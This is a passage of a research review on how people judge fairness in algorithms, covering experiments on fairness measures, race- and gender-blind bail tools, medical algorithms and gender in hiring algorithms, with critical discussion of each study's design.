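### Newer studies of fairness measures

Equal outcomes did much less well when *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) asked people to choose a measure outright. The 109 participants in Zurich, all with a background in science or engineering, read about an algorithm that gave unemployed people places on a job-coaching programme. They saw tables of its right and wrong predictions for Black and white job seekers. Of the 54 who chose without guidance, 19 picked equal accuracy, 17 picked equal opportunity and 14 picked equal outcomes. Equal opportunity means that Black and white job seekers who would find a job if coached are equally likely to get a place.

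The other 55 participants first answered questions about who benefits from coaching and who deserves it, and their answers determined their measure. Equal opportunity was the result for 31 of them, and equal accuracy for only 6. Much of this apparent shift in opinion came from the design of the questions. Half of the possible combinations of answers led to equal opportunity, so people who answered at random would have ended up with it about half the time.

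Morse, Teodorescu and Bart (2024), in *Perceptions of Algorithmic Criteria*, showed 575 American workers a job advertisement with a notice about the company's screening algorithm. Depending on their group, workers read that the algorithm was blind to characteristics such as race and gender, that it ensured equal outcomes, or that it ensured equal opportunities for qualified applicants. A control group read only a general promise of fairness. Workers rated the procedure's fairness on a five-point scale, giving the blind algorithm 3.57, equal opportunity 3.39, the control 3.35 and equal outcomes 3.31.

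Only the blind notice clearly conveyed its message. People who read about equal outcomes or equal opportunity were not significantly more likely than the control group to say that the algorithm ensured them, so their ratings are weak evidence of what they think of those measures. The blind notice also included the claim that blindness ensures equal treatment and did not mention proxies or unequal results, so the small advantage for blindness is what one would expect if people believed the notice.

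Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, found that people's views about the harm done by different mistakes did not predict which measure they wanted to equalise. They were testing whether aaversion to the most harmful mistake, such as jailing someone who would have turned up for trial, could explain the bail results. They showed 213 Americans graphs modelled on those in the bail experiment, but about intensive care, access to medical devices by face recognition, and fraud checks on rent payments. Participants had clear views about harm. For individual patients, they rated wrongly withholding intensive care at 1.89 on a scale from 0 to 2, and wrongly providing it at 1.06. Overall preferences about what to equalise did not differ significantly between the settings.

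### How the question affects the answer

The studies disagree about what people want, and they also asked in very different ways.

| Study | What participants saw | Question | Most favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison and colleagues | Bar graphs of two models | Which would you choose? | Equal false positive rates over equal accuracy |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Predictions for ten people | Which is more discriminatory? | Equal outcomes |
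| *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* | Accuracies in a sentence | How fair is each? | Depended on the separate models |
| Kandul and colleagues | Tables of right and wrong predictions | Which measure suits this case? | Equal accuracy, narrowly, without guidance |
| Morse and colleagues | A company's notice | How fair is the procedure? | Blindness |

The disagreement probably has more to do with the format than the setting. People's preferences hardly changed between crime and skin cancer when they looked at ten predictions, or across three other settings when they looked at graphs.

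Harrison and colleagues suspect that the pictures of ten people made equal outcomes the easiest measure to see. A participant can tell at a glance that an algorithm flagged mostly Black women. To work out a false negative rate, the participant has to find the people in each group who reoffended, count the ones the algorithm missed, and divide. With ten people split by race and gender, each group has only two or three members, so one mistake can change a rate a lot. The graphs in the bail experiment showed rates that were already calculated. Participants in that experiment also had to choose between two measures, whereas an algorithm in the ten-person questions could be worse on several measures at once.

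The word "discriminatory" may itself have affected participants' answers. It directs attention to differences between groups, while "which would you choose?" lets participants also consider accuracy, public safety and anything else they care about.

To make the arithmetic easier, Srivastava and colleagues showed 20 participants the calculated gaps under all four definitions. Equal outcomes still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 on crime, which counts against the idea that people favoured it only because it was easy to see. On skin cancer it matched 9 of 20, down from 73% in the main study. The researchers treat both results as confirmation, but the second is not a majority, and the fall is larger than chance would usually produce. Ease of counting may matter more in medicine, where people perhaps have weaker views about how many members of each group an algorithm should flag.

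The choice of measure can also change how fair the same algorithm looks. The participants in Zurich each chose a measure and used it to calculate the gap between white and Black job seekers. Those who chose accuracy found that the algorithm was 77% accurate for white job seekers and 72% accurate for Black job seekers, and rated its fairness 4.2 out of 7 on average. Those who chose equal outcomes found that the algorithm gave places to 88% of white and 67% of Black job seekers, and rated it 2.95. Because participants chose their own measures, those who already thought the algorithm fair may have been drawn to accuracy. But when Kandul and colleagues analysed both the choice of measure and the size of the gap, only the size of the gap predicted the ratings.

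## The experiment that told people blinding could harm Black and female defendants

In the experiments on fairness measures, participants could see that a blind model gave two groups unequal results, but nobody told them that leaving out race might be the cause. Nyarko and colleagues did tell participants this, to find out whether people object to using race and gender on principle or because they expect it to hurt Black people and women.

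### What participants read

The main survey took place in July 2020. The 1,009 American participants read that a judge usually decides whether an accused person stays in jail until trial. They then considered a proposal to use a tool that assesses the defendant's risk to the public. For half of them the question was whether the tool should take account of race, and for the other half it was gender. The researchers also varied at random what people read before answering:

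- 126 people read nothing more.
- 120 people read a short argument, attributed to unnamed experts, for letting the tool use race or gender.
- 613 people saw how many defendants two versions of the tool would release, according to a hypothetical study.

These groups add up to 859. The other 150 people presumably saw the version with real data from Broward County.

The argument about race was Mayson's point that police often arrest Black men for minor offences but let white men go. If a Black man and a white man each have three arrests, a race-blind tool that treats them as equally risky therefore overestimates the Black man's risk and discriminates by race. Mayson had offered this only as a possibility, but participants read it as fact.

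The argument about gender had the same structure. Women are much less likely than men to commit violent crimes, including after release. A gender-blind tool ignores this difference, so it overestimates women's risk and discriminates against them. This claim has better evidence than the one about race.

Everyone then chose between a blind tool and a group-specific one. The researchers scored the answers −3 for strongly preferring the blind tool, −1 for slightly preferring it, 1 for slightly preferring the group-specific tool and 3 for strongly preferring it. The question had no neutral answer.

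### How far the argument moved people

Among those who read nothing more, 90% preferred the race-blind tool, and 76% strongly preferred it. Those percentages imply an average between −2.3 and −2.1 on the scale. People often explained their choice in moral terms. One called the use of race "morally wrong" and added that "our country is better than that".

The gender-blind tool had less support, at 65%. Of the people who preferred the gender-specific tool, 55% mentioned that women are less likely to commit crimes. Many participants therefore knew the main point of the argument about gender before anyone presented it to them.

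Among those who read the argument, the average preference was close to 0 for both race and gender, and Nyarko and colleagues could no longer rule out that people had no preference overall. The argument's effect is much more certain for race than for gender. If the argument made no difference, a gap as large as the one for race would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time, and a gap as large as the one for gender would occur 4.8% of the time. The gender result only just meets the usual 5% standard, and would fail a stricter one that allowed for testing both race and gender.

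The argument raised the average rating for race by about 2 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Because one person's rating can rise by at most 6 points, at least a third of participants must have answered differently than they would have without the argument. Those participants' objection to using race was therefore not absolute.

An average near 0 doesn't show approval, though. It could mean that most people had only slight preferences, or that half strongly wanted the race-blind tool and half strongly wanted the other. Only about 60 people read each version of the argument, and their answers were spread across the scale, so the true average could easily be 0.6 points higher or lower. Nyarko and colleagues write that the use of race or gender "may be politically viable" if it improves results for the protected group. Their figures show at most that Americans might be evenly divided within an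 hour of reading a good argument for it.

### Computer scientists and lawyers

The researchers repeated the survey with 209 computer scientists in August 2020 and 249 practising lawyers in September, reasoning that computer scientists design algorithms and lawyers regulate them. Some of these participants read the argument, and the others read nothing more. None saw release rates.

Both professions initially preferred blind tools about as much as the public did, and the argument changed their views by a similar amount. Nyarko and colleagues were surprised that this was true of lawyers, who have been among the most vocal defenders of blindness as an ethical requirement. Lawyers might also know that courts are very suspicious of the open use of race, which would be a reason to resist the argument even if they found it convincing.

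The similarity is only approximate. Each version had 50 to 65 readers per profession, so the experiment might not have detected a difference even if the argument had moved lawyers a full point less than computer scientists. Still, the result makes it unlikely that members of the public changed their minds only because they knew nothing about algorithms or discrimination law.

### Release rates instead of an argument

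The 613 people in the third group saw pictures of 100 Black and 100 white defendants, or 100 women and 100 men, with the number of each that each tool would release. The blind tool always released 50 of each. The group-specific tool also released 100 defendants in total, but 30, 45, 50, 55 or 70 of them were Black or female, depending on the version. In the version most favourable to Black defendants, it released 70 Black and 30 white defendants. Participants answered a question to check that they understood which tool released more Black or female defendants, and the researchers asked them to assume that the results would hold in their own state.

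Support for the group-specific tool rose with the share of Black or female defendants it released. In these versions of the experiment, participants read nothing about accuracy, so the trend is fairly direct evidence that people care about who goes to jail.

For race, however, support was never as high as after the expert argument, even when the race-specific tool released 70 Black defendants instead of 50. Nyarko and colleagues say they don't know why, but suggest that the examples in the argument were easier to relate to than the numbers. Some participants repeated those examples when they explained their choice.

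Another possible reason is that the blind tool always released equal shares of each group, so the race-specific tool could help Black defendants only by creating a gap in their favour. Anyone who wanted equal release rates had a reason to choose the blind tool in four of the five versions and no reason to choose the race-specific tool in any of them. In the expert argument, by contrast, the tool used race to correct a mistake.

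Blind tools rarely produce such equal results in practice, and COMPAS did not in Broward County. A fairer test of the argument would compare a blind tool that releases 40 Black and 60 white defendants with a race-specific tool that releases 50 of each. Harrison and colleagues offered participants a similar choice between a blind model and one that used race, and found no significant preference for either. Nyarko and colleagues found close to the same result after the expert argument.

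### What people assume when nobody tells them

People who read nothing gave almost the same answers about race as people who read that the race-specific tool would release fewer than half of Black defendants. Nyarko and colleagues infer that people assume by default that using race will put more Black defendants in jail. If people had expected race to make no difference, reading that fewer would be released should have lowered their support.

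The two groups' answers about gender did differ somewhat, which fits the explanations people wrote. Some of those who read nothing expected a gender-specific tool to treat women more leniently, so the information that it would detain more women would have been new to them.

The inference about race is plausible, but three-quarters of the people who read nothing had already chosen the most negative answer available. If the bad news made people like them dislike the race-specific tool more, their answers could not have shown it. Someone who objects to racial classification in itself would also give the same answer in either group, whatever they assumed about release rates.

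The version in which both tools released 50 people from each group is more revealing, because someone who cares only about release rates has no reason to prefer either tool. Support for the race-specific tool grew with the number of Black defendants released. Even at 70, it was below the near-zero level seen with the expert argument, so at 50 the average was probably well below 0. If so, many people wanted race left out even when using it would make no difference to how many Black defendants went free. They may have thought that classifying people by race is wrong in itself, or that a tool shouldn't use race without a good reason.

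### The reasons people gave

After choosing a tool, participants explained their choice in their own words. Hardly any mentioned outcomes, even among those who had just read an argument about them. Only two people clearly said they preferred the race-specific tool because it would release more Black defendants. Many said it would make better predictions. One wrote that it would "do a better job at predicting those who pose a risk".

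Participants then read two reasons for keeping race or gender out of the tool and picked the one closer to their own view. The process-based reason was that it is wrong to categorise people by race, because a Black defendant's release would then depend on what other Black defendants had done. The outcome-based reason was that using race could lead to the detention of more Black defendants. Of those who had read nothing, 25% chose the outcome-based reason, compared with 32% of everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance.

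People who picked the outcome-based reason responded more strongly to the expert argument. Nyarko and colleagues call them "closet consequentialists", meaning people who talk about principles but judge by results, and attribute much of the overall shift to them. The evidence is thin because only about 16 people who had read nothing about race picked this reason, and a similar number picked it after the argument.

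This group also could not have produced the whole shift. If the argument raised the average for race from −2.2 to 0, and 32% of people moved all the way to 3, they would account for about 1.7 points of the 2.2-point rise. The remaining 68%, who picked the process-based reason, would still have had to move up by about 0.8 points on average. Nyarko and colleagues did find that these people became more open to the race-specific tool.

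The true share of people who judge by outcomes could be higher than a third, because the reasons offered did not fit some participants' views. The second group had just read that leaving out race hurts Black defendants, but the outcome-based reason was that using race hurts them. Someone who believed the argument and cared deeply about Black defendants would have had to reject that reason as false. People who wanted the tool to use race also had to pick a reason for not using it, and neither reason was about accuracy.

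The question about reasons came after the argument, so the argument could also have changed which reason people picked. Nyarko and colleagues reply that the share of people picking each reason was similar whether or not they had read an argument. That makes a large change unlikely, but some people could have switched in each direction without altering the totals.

The process-based reason also emphasised treating people as individuals, and the expert argument can appeal to someone who holds that view. A tool that treats three arrests for trivial offences the same as three for serious ones misjudges the individual defendant. People who accepted the race-specific tool on those grounds would have kept their principle and concluded that the race-blind tool violated it.

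### What else could explain the shift

The experiment can't separate the effects of the two claims in the expert argument, that using race would help Black defendants and that it would make the tool more accurate. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked people in 2016 to suppose only that race improved accuracy, the share who accepted its use doubled, so accuracy may account for a good part of the shift here too. The written explanations also support this. The release-rate versions show that outcomes matter even when accuracy isn't mentioned, but for race they had a weaker effect than the expert argument.

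Participants also read only the case against blinding. They learned that experts favoured using race and that the blind tool "discriminates". An opponent could have pointed out that a race-specific tool would jail a white man and release a Black man with the same record, or that in many places using race would raise Black defendants' scores. Nyarko and colleagues wanted the passage to resemble media coverage, and think a longer explanation might have persuaded more people. But a public debate about race and bail would hardly leave out the other side. Information about injustice doesn't always change minds either. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) found that it had no effect on views of algorithms that favour marginalised groups.

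The argument about race, that police arrest Black men for minor offences, may have been unusually easy to believe in July 2020, when Americans were still protesting against the police killing of George Floyd.

None of the versions described the effect on public safety. Nyarko and colleagues defend this partly by saying that nobody's written answer implied a need for it, though people seldom ask for facts they haven't thought of. A reader of the gender argument could easily conclude that releasing more women carries little risk, whereas someone who saw only that a tool released 70 Black defendants instead of 50 had to guess how that would affect crime. Different guesses could explain some of the gap between how people responded to the argument and how they responded to the numbers.

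### Principle or means to an end

Nyarko and colleagues conclude that a large share of the public sees blindness as a way to get fair outcomes and not as a moral requirement. Participants might instead think that using race is wrong whatever the consequences, or that it is wrong in itself but a large enough benefit can outweigh the wrong. A good enough argument would change the answers of people with this last view as well as those who see blindness as a way to get fair outcomes. The shift therefore rules out only the view that using race is wrong whatever the consequences, and only for participants who changed their answers.

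Research on human employers suggests that the third view is common. Kuhn and Osaki (2023), in *When is Discrimination Unfair?*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how fair it was for an employer to reject an equally qualified applicant because of race. The rejected applicant was Black in some stories and white in others. The employer's motive also varied, from personal dislike to reliable statistics about job performance.

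Participants of every political leaning tried to apply the same standard whatever the rejected applicant's race. Moderates and liberals also disapproved more strongly when the rejected applicant was Black, which Kuhn and Osaki attribute to concern for the poorer group. These two aims conflict, because disapproving more strongly when the applicant is Black means not applying the same standard. For two-thirds of participants, the race of the rejected applicant changed halfway through the survey, and Kuhn and Osaki assumed that people would start to worry about consistency only then. By comparing ratings before and after the change, they estimated that moderates and liberals who cared about both aims gave them roughly equal weight.

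This standard requires people to judge an act the same way whoever it harms, which is not quite the same as wanting employers to ignore race. Conservatives also held to the standard, but they rated the employers' decisions as slightly more fair than unfair. Still, the study shows that people can care about both an even-handed rule and who ends up worse off, and trade one against the other. The bail results suggest a similar trade-off. People probably preferred the race-blind tool when race made no difference to release rates, and many gave up that preference when they read that ignoring race was unjust to Black defendants.

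### When helping a group costs accuracy

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment, which Nyarko and colleagues presented at a conference on equity and algorithms in 2021. *Bias Is Not Color Blind* (2025) deals with a related problem in hiring, where employers may need to consider gender or race to choose the best candidates because the selection test favours one group.

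The closest later test with the general public separates two claims that the expert argument combined. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked 1,975 Americans to choose between two algorithms for lending, insurance or health care in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*. The "equal treatment" algorithm left out attributes such as race and gender, but it misclassified women, people of colour or people with disabilities more often than others. The "equal impact" algorithm removed this gap but was less accurate overall. Each participant made 12 choices, with randomly varied figures.

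People chose the equal-impact algorithm over the equal-treatment algorithm 53.5% of the time. They chose it 65% of the time when it was 5 percentage points less accurate and 39% of the time when it was 20 points less accurate. They also chose it more often when the equal-treatment algorithm left a larger gap between groups, from 47% of the time with a 5% gap to 61% with a 20% gap.

Mourali and colleagues worried that people might not have understood these percentages, so they ran a second experiment, about bank loans, with 594 people and more concrete numbers. In one version, the equal-treatment algorithm wrongly refused 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women, while the equal-impact algorithm wrongly refused 15 of every 100 in both groups. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose the equal-impact algorithm.

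| Accuracy lost | Chose the equal-impact algorithm |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 83% |
| 5 points | 68% |
| 10 points | 38% |
| 15 points | 15% |

The probability also rose with the size of the gap, from 29% when women's rate of wrongful refusals was 4 points higher than men's to 73% when it was 20 points higher.

Many people will give up some accuracy to treat groups more equally, but most of them won't give up a lot. In the argument that Nyarko and colleagues used, there was no such trade-off, because the race-specific tool was both fairer to Black defendants and more accurate. That is about the most favourable case anyone could make for the tool. Support would probably be lower if using race helped Black defendants but made predictions worse.

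The comparison isn't exact, because participants in the second experiment read only that the equal-impact algorithm "made adjustments", and some may not have realised that such adjustments can require an algorithm to use gender. In the first experiment, choices were evenly split on average, but Democrats chose the equal-impact algorithm 66% of the time and Republicans 33%.

### Race in medical algorithms

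Few people object when doctors use race, which suggests that most don't think classifying people by race is wrong in itself. Diao, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms*, surveyed 1,750 American adults in September 2024. They found that 79.8% preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, while 20.1% wanted race left out. When asked about an algorithm that predicts cancer risk, 8.8% were uncomfortable with its use of race, compared with 22.3% for postcode and 39.3% for income.

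The phrase "all available information" makes one answer sound more sensible, and a different wording drew less support for using race. When given the statement that there are no circumstances in which a doctor should use their race, 49.7% of people disagreed and 22.0% agreed. If the doctor discussed how and why they were using race, 8.3% were uncomfortable, compared with 31.3% if the doctor used it without asking.

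*Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* reports similar views among 994 volunteers in 43 countries, surveyed in January 2026. Only 12.8% agreed that medicine should never use race or ethnicity. When they had to choose between versions of real calculators for lung function, kidney function and heart risk, 40.0% to 47.6% preferred the version that included race, while 16.7% to 28.2% preferred the version without it.

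These surveys make a general taboo on using race as a feature unlikely, but they don't show that people object to it in bail cases only because of the outcomes. A patient usually gains from a better estimate of their own risk, while a defendant with a high score can lose their freedom for the benefit of others. Someone could therefore consistently believe that the state must never use race to decide whom to lock up and still want a doctor to use it. Researchers could test whether medicine is different by adapting the bail experiment to diabetes, using the real figures from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues instead of a hypothetical study.

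### What Black Americans think

In the medical survey, 28.8% of Black respondents and 30.4% of Hispanic respondents wanted race left out, compared with 17.1% of white respondents. The people a race-conscious model is supposed to help may therefore be more wary of it than others are. We can learn little about this from the bail experiment, because a sample of 1,009 that matches the US population includes about 130 Black participants, and only about 16 of them would have been among those who read nothing more.

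*Net versus relative impacts in public policy automation* asked 973 Black Americans about automated systems for pretrial detention and traffic-camera fines. The researchers randomly varied the gap between racial groups and the overall change in how many people the system harmed. Respondents were willing to accept some disparity in return for certain improvements for their community. They did not have to say whether a system should use race, but the study shows that people concerned about outcomes may care about the gap between groups, the overall change in harm, or both. A bail tool that halves the number of Black defendants in jail and reduces the number of white defendants even more would widen the relative gap, and some Black Americans would still want it. Nyarko and colleagues could not detect this preference, because in their release-rate versions any increase in the number of Black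 defendants released came with an equal fall in the number of white defendants released.

### The proposal to audit both models

Nyarko and colleagues propose that policymakers build and compare two models, a group-specific one that uses race or gender and a blind one that doesn't. Policymakers would use the group-specific model if it benefits the protected group more or harms it less, and the blind model otherwise.

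In the earlier example, a court using a 22% threshold would adopt the model with gender, which keeps 1,000 women out of jail. At 28%, it would adopt the blind model, because using gender makes no difference to women there. If adding race raised Black defendants' scores, the court would leave race out. The proposal therefore allows a model to use group membership only when doing so favours the protected group. Whether a model favours women depends heavily on which harms the court counts, since the 1,000 women would commit 200 offences if released, and some of the victims would be women.

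An audit could also miss the harm that participants read about if both models predict new arrests, because unequal policing distorts new arrests as much as past ones. Adding race may then raise Black defendants' scores, so the auditors would favour the blind model even if it already overestimates those defendants' risk of committing a crime. To catch this, the auditors would need a measure of reoffending that depends less on the police.

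It is also doubtful whether an audit would be legal. Nyarko and colleagues discuss *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven threw out a promotion test for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough to be promoted. The Supreme Court ruled in favour of the firefighters who would have been promoted. Nyarko and colleagues think an audit might be upheld even though New Haven's decision was not. The case concerned employment law, not the Constitution, and the firefighters had already taken the test, some after months of study. An audit could use historical data and finish before any defendant received a score. Officials could also announce from the start that they wanted to reduce unequal outcomes, so that nobody would expect a tool that ignored race.

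In 2020, when courts still allowed universities to consider race in admissions, Nyarko and colleagues cited this as the leading example of a lawful race-conscious policy. The example no longer holds, because the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023. An audit that could lead to a gender-specific tool has better legal prospects, since courts apply a less strict test to gender than to race.

Nyarko and colleagues also recognise that a government could use the same reasoning to disguise deliberate discrimination. They suggest making blind models the default and requiring strong evidence for any exception. Officials would then have to publish something like the release rates in the experiment, which won less support for using race than the expert argument did.

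## Gender in hiring algorithms when participants have money at stake

Participants in the bail and medical surveys had nothing to gain or lose from their answers. Economists have tested preferences more directly by letting people choose who or what will judge them, then paying them according to the result. Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler (2022), in *Aversion to Hiring Algorithms*, used this method to study gender in a small online labour market. The journal *Management Science* published the final version in January 2026.

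### A manager or an algorithm

The researchers recruited Americans through Prolific, 744 to act as workers and 754 as managers. Workers had two minutes for each of three tasks. The first was 12 Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve completing a visual pattern, and the second was counting the zeros in 12 grids of digits. The third, called the job task, mixed seven puzzles with five grids. Workers earned 15 pence for each correct answer in one task picked at random.

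Each worker then competed with another for a job that paid an extra 50 pence, and chose whether a manager or an algorithm would decide between them. Managers and the algorithm both used the scores from the first two tasks to predict who had done better at the job task. Managers first studied the full results of 20 workers, while the algorithm learned from at least 200. Managers earned £2 if their choice in a randomly selected pair was correct. Managers always knew each worker's gender, but what workers read about the algorithm varied across three groups of about 250.

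| What workers knew about the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| It used scores and gender | 46.7% |
| It used scores only | 59.1% |
| It used scores and gender, and they saw its formula | 50.6% |

The rise of 12 percentage points for the gender-blind algorithm is too large to put down to chance. The small rise after an explanation is not. This was the formula that workers in the third group saw:

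predicted job score = 0.33 × puzzles solved + 0.39 × grids counted − 0.35 (if male) + 2.6

A woman who solved 4 puzzles and counted 6 grids gets a predicted score of 6.26, and a man with the same results gets 5.91. The algorithm would hire her even if he had solved 5 puzzles, because his score would then be 6.24.

The formula subtracts points from men because men did worse at the job task than women with the same earlier scores. Dargnies and colleagues suggest that women may have learned more from practice. An algorithm that ignores gender therefore underrates women here, much as a gender-blind bail tool overestimates their risk. The workers who read that the algorithm ignored gender were not told that fewer women would be hired as a result.

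### Objecting to gender or expecting to lose by it

A worker might prefer the blind algorithm because they think gender should have no part in hiring, or because they expect an algorithm that uses gender to count theirs against them. The experiment was not designed to separate these motives, but its results offer some clues.

Self-interest influenced whether workers chose the algorithm or the manager. The researchers asked workers how many men each evaluator would hire out of 100 people, and paid 25 pence for a guess within five of the correct number. For every ten extra men that workers expected the algorithm to hire, compared with the managers, women were about 8 percentage points less likely to choose the algorithm and men were about 4 points more likely to choose it.

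Workers' concern for their own chances seems less able to explain why they preferred the blind algorithm. If that concern were the reason, the effect should shrink once the analysis accounts for whom they expected each evaluator to favour. Instead, it rose from 12.5 points to 14.1. The effect was also not significantly stronger among people who thought the algorithm was biased against their own gender, and it did not differ significantly between men and women. However, the groups were too small to rule out such differences. With roughly 125 men and 125 women in each, the experiment could easily have missed a ten-point gap between men and women.

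The formula showed workers that the algorithm favoured women. If workers cared only about money, seeing the formula should have led women to choose the algorithm more often and men less often. Dargnies and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in how men and women responded. Some workers may have disliked the use of gender even when it helped them. Others may not have understood the formula, which the researchers acknowledge could have been hard to follow.

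The stakes were also very low. Choosing an evaluator that was 20 percentage points less likely to hire them cost workers 10 pence on average. With so little to lose, workers could choose on principle or without thinking very hard. Only 50.5% chose the evaluator that was more likely to hire them, about as many as if they had chosen at random.

Dargnies and colleagues interpret their result as showing that people prefer no discrimination, whether it helps or hurts them, and as support for European proposals to ban profiling by gender and ethnicity. The first conclusion seems plausible to me only in a weak form, because 41% of the workers who could have had a gender-blind algorithm still chose a manager who knew their gender. The experiment also gives little support to a ban meant to help women, since the algorithm that used gender favoured them.

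Stated opinions look more self-interested. Morse and colleagues found that job applicants rated a blind screening algorithm the fairest. Northeastern University's *Job applicants perceive AI-powered hiring process as more fair* adds that most of this effect came from women and non-binary people, and that it was not significant among men. Women may expect an employer's algorithm to use gender against them, whereas the workers in Dargnies and colleagues' study had little idea whether the algorithm would favor men or women. On average, they guessed that 52 of every 100 people it hired would be men.

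### Deciding whether to apply

In that experiment every worker was a candidate. Real job seekers can stay away, and several newer experiments measure whether they do.

Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke (2026), in *Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency*, had participants write a job application and choose between entering it in a competition with a high payoff for success and taking a safe payment. Each participant made this choice four times, for a human evaluator, for ChatGPT, and for two arrangements that combined them. The researchers randomly assigned whether evaluators would be told a participant's gender. The share of women who entered was 4.6 percentage points lower when ChatGPT alone evaluated applications than when a human alone did, and the share of men was 3.2 points lower. Disclosing gender had no detectable effect.

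Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants faced a different choice from the workers in Dargnies and colleagues' study, which could explain why the results seem to conflict. Dargnies and colleagues' workers could avoid a manager who knew their gender by choosing an algorithm that didn't use it. Irlenbusch and colleagues' participants faced the same rule about gender whichever evaluator they had, so the rule gave them no reason to favour one over another. It could still have affected whether they applied, but apparently it didn't. Telling a language model someone's gender also differs from announcing that a formula uses it, since the model may not use the information.

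Fairness ratings and applications can also point to different algorithms. Ip (2025), in *Inclusive AI in hiring*, ran mock labour markets in which people decided whether to apply for a competitive job. Participants thought gender-blind algorithms the fairest, but the algorithms that attracted the most women were those that ensured men and women an equal chance of success. An employer who relied on the ratings would choose one algorithm, and an employer who wanted more women to apply would choose the other. (Opinions of models that go further and favour marginalised applicants are a separate matter.)

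Hiding gender from human recruiters can also affect who applies. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) compared CVs that showed age and gender with CVs that hid them, in an experiment with a coding task. More people who did not fit the stereotype for the job applied when age and gender were hidden.

All of this evidence comes from simulated markets. Chiplunkar (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions*, registered a trial on a real job platform that randomly assigned employers to receive wage suggestions from the platform's usual algorithm, suggestions from a gender-blind one, or no suggestions. The platform's priorities changed, and the trial ended after a one-month pilot.

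### When a person makes the final decision

In Dargnies and colleagues' experiment, the algorithm made the hiring decisions. In practice, a person often decides with the help of an algorithm's recommendations, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of hiring systems. Having a person involved changes the effect of leaving gender out of the algorithm, because that person usually knows the candidate's gender.

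Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, use a mathematical model to show that when the person making the final decisions is biased, leaving gender out of the prediction may not reduce the gap between men and women in those decisions, and can even widen it.

For example, a recruiter might use CVs to predict how candidates would score on a skills test, for a job that requires a score of 58. Half the candidates with a certain CV are women, and the men and women both average 60, but the recruiter wrongly believes that the men outscore the women by 10 points. When a gender-blind assistant reports that candidates with this CV average 60, the recruiter assumes that the men average 65 and the women 55, and hires only the men. If a gender-specific assistant instead reports an average of 60 for each gender, a recruiter who trusts it has no reason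 to adjust for gender and hires both.

The blind assistant's prediction was accurate and treated men and women identically, but the recruiter still lacked some information and relied on a prejudice in its place.

The result would reverse if women with this CV really averaged 55 and men 65, but the recruiter believed there was no difference. The blind assistant would then lead to equal estimates, while the gender-specific one would create a 10-point gap. So the gender-specific prediction narrows the gap when the recruiter exaggerates or imagines a difference, but only if the recruiter believes the assistant over their own hunch.

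Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment, for which they planned to recruit 1,250 American adults through Prolific. Participants judged other people's skills with help from an assistant that gave them averages for people with given characteristics, and the researchers varied the information behind those averages. Predictions that used gender-specific information could reduce the average gender gap in participants' decisions. This is evidence that the mechanism can work with real people as well as in the model. How often it would work in hiring depends on what recruiters believe, and a single task isn't enough to establish that.

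Managers in Dargnies and colleagues' experiment underestimated women's advantage, a mistake that a gender-specific prediction could correct. The researchers paired workers with similar earlier scores, and women were 62.6% of the better performers in these pairs. Managers noticed the pattern, but only 56.1% of the people they hired were women.

The algorithm erred in the opposite direction, and 84.9% of its hires were women. It always picks the candidate with the higher prediction, even when the difference is small, so in closely matched pairs the 0.35 points for gender often decided who was hired. It still chose correctly more often than the managers did (66.9% versus 55.9%). In randomly matched pairs, only 53.1% of its hires would have been women. The same weight on gender can therefore have little effect on who gets hired or result in mostly women being hired, depending on how candidates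 are paired. People asked whether an algorithm should "use gender" can't know which of these outcomes they are judging.

A field study by Avery and colleagues (2024), summarised by Irlenbusch and colleagues, fits the idea that a good prediction can displace a recruiter's bias. Human evaluators scored women lower than men when they could see names. The gap disappeared when the researchers hid the names, and also when evaluators saw the names alongside an AI score. An employer can thus hide gender from the recruiter or give the recruiter a better estimate, but removing gender only from the algorithm does neither.

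Wömmel's *Algorithmic Fairness: The Role of Beliefs* (2025) examines how people's beliefs affect their use of algorithmic predictions. In the experiment, participants estimate how likely each of eight workers is to have scored in the top half on a maths and science quiz, then see an algorithm's predictions and may revise their estimates. Some learn that the algorithm left out gender, and others that it left out whether the worker was born in an odd or even month. Neither fact helps to predict scores, so the predictions are the same in every version. If participants hold on to their first estimates more when gender is left out than when birth month is, they must be reacting to the omission of gender itself rather than to any difference in the predictions.

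### Choosing as an employer

In *Gender Representation and the Adoption of Hiring Algorithms*, MBA students and executives considered hiring algorithms, most of which would have improved performance a lot. They were half as likely to recommend an algorithm that reduced the number of women hired as one that left the number unchanged or raised it. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for job performance, and they ruled out fear of breaking the law as the cause. They found no such effect for age or country of origin.

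These participants were reacting to the results, while the workers who preferred a blind algorithm were reacting to the use of gender as an input. The two preferences conflict whenever leaving out gender means hiring fewer women, as it did in Dargnies and colleagues' market.

Many employers would rather not look at a candidate's gender, even to correct for a biased test. In the three experiments in *Bias Is Not Color Blind*, 3,621 people, including hiring professionals, had to pick the best candidate for a job. They knew that the selection test favoured people of a certain race or gender, and could reveal each candidate's race and gender to correct for this. More than half chose not to. When the bias came from something like the time of day a candidate took the test, only 30% chose not to reveal that information.

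Both kinds of information would have improved the choice, so a general dislike of extra information can't explain the difference. Those who avoided the information worried more about how they would appear to others and to themselves. Some of the workers who chose a blind algorithm may have had a similar motive, though they chose alone at a computer and so could only have been concerned with how they appeared to themselves.

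## What people conclude when they can see which features a model used

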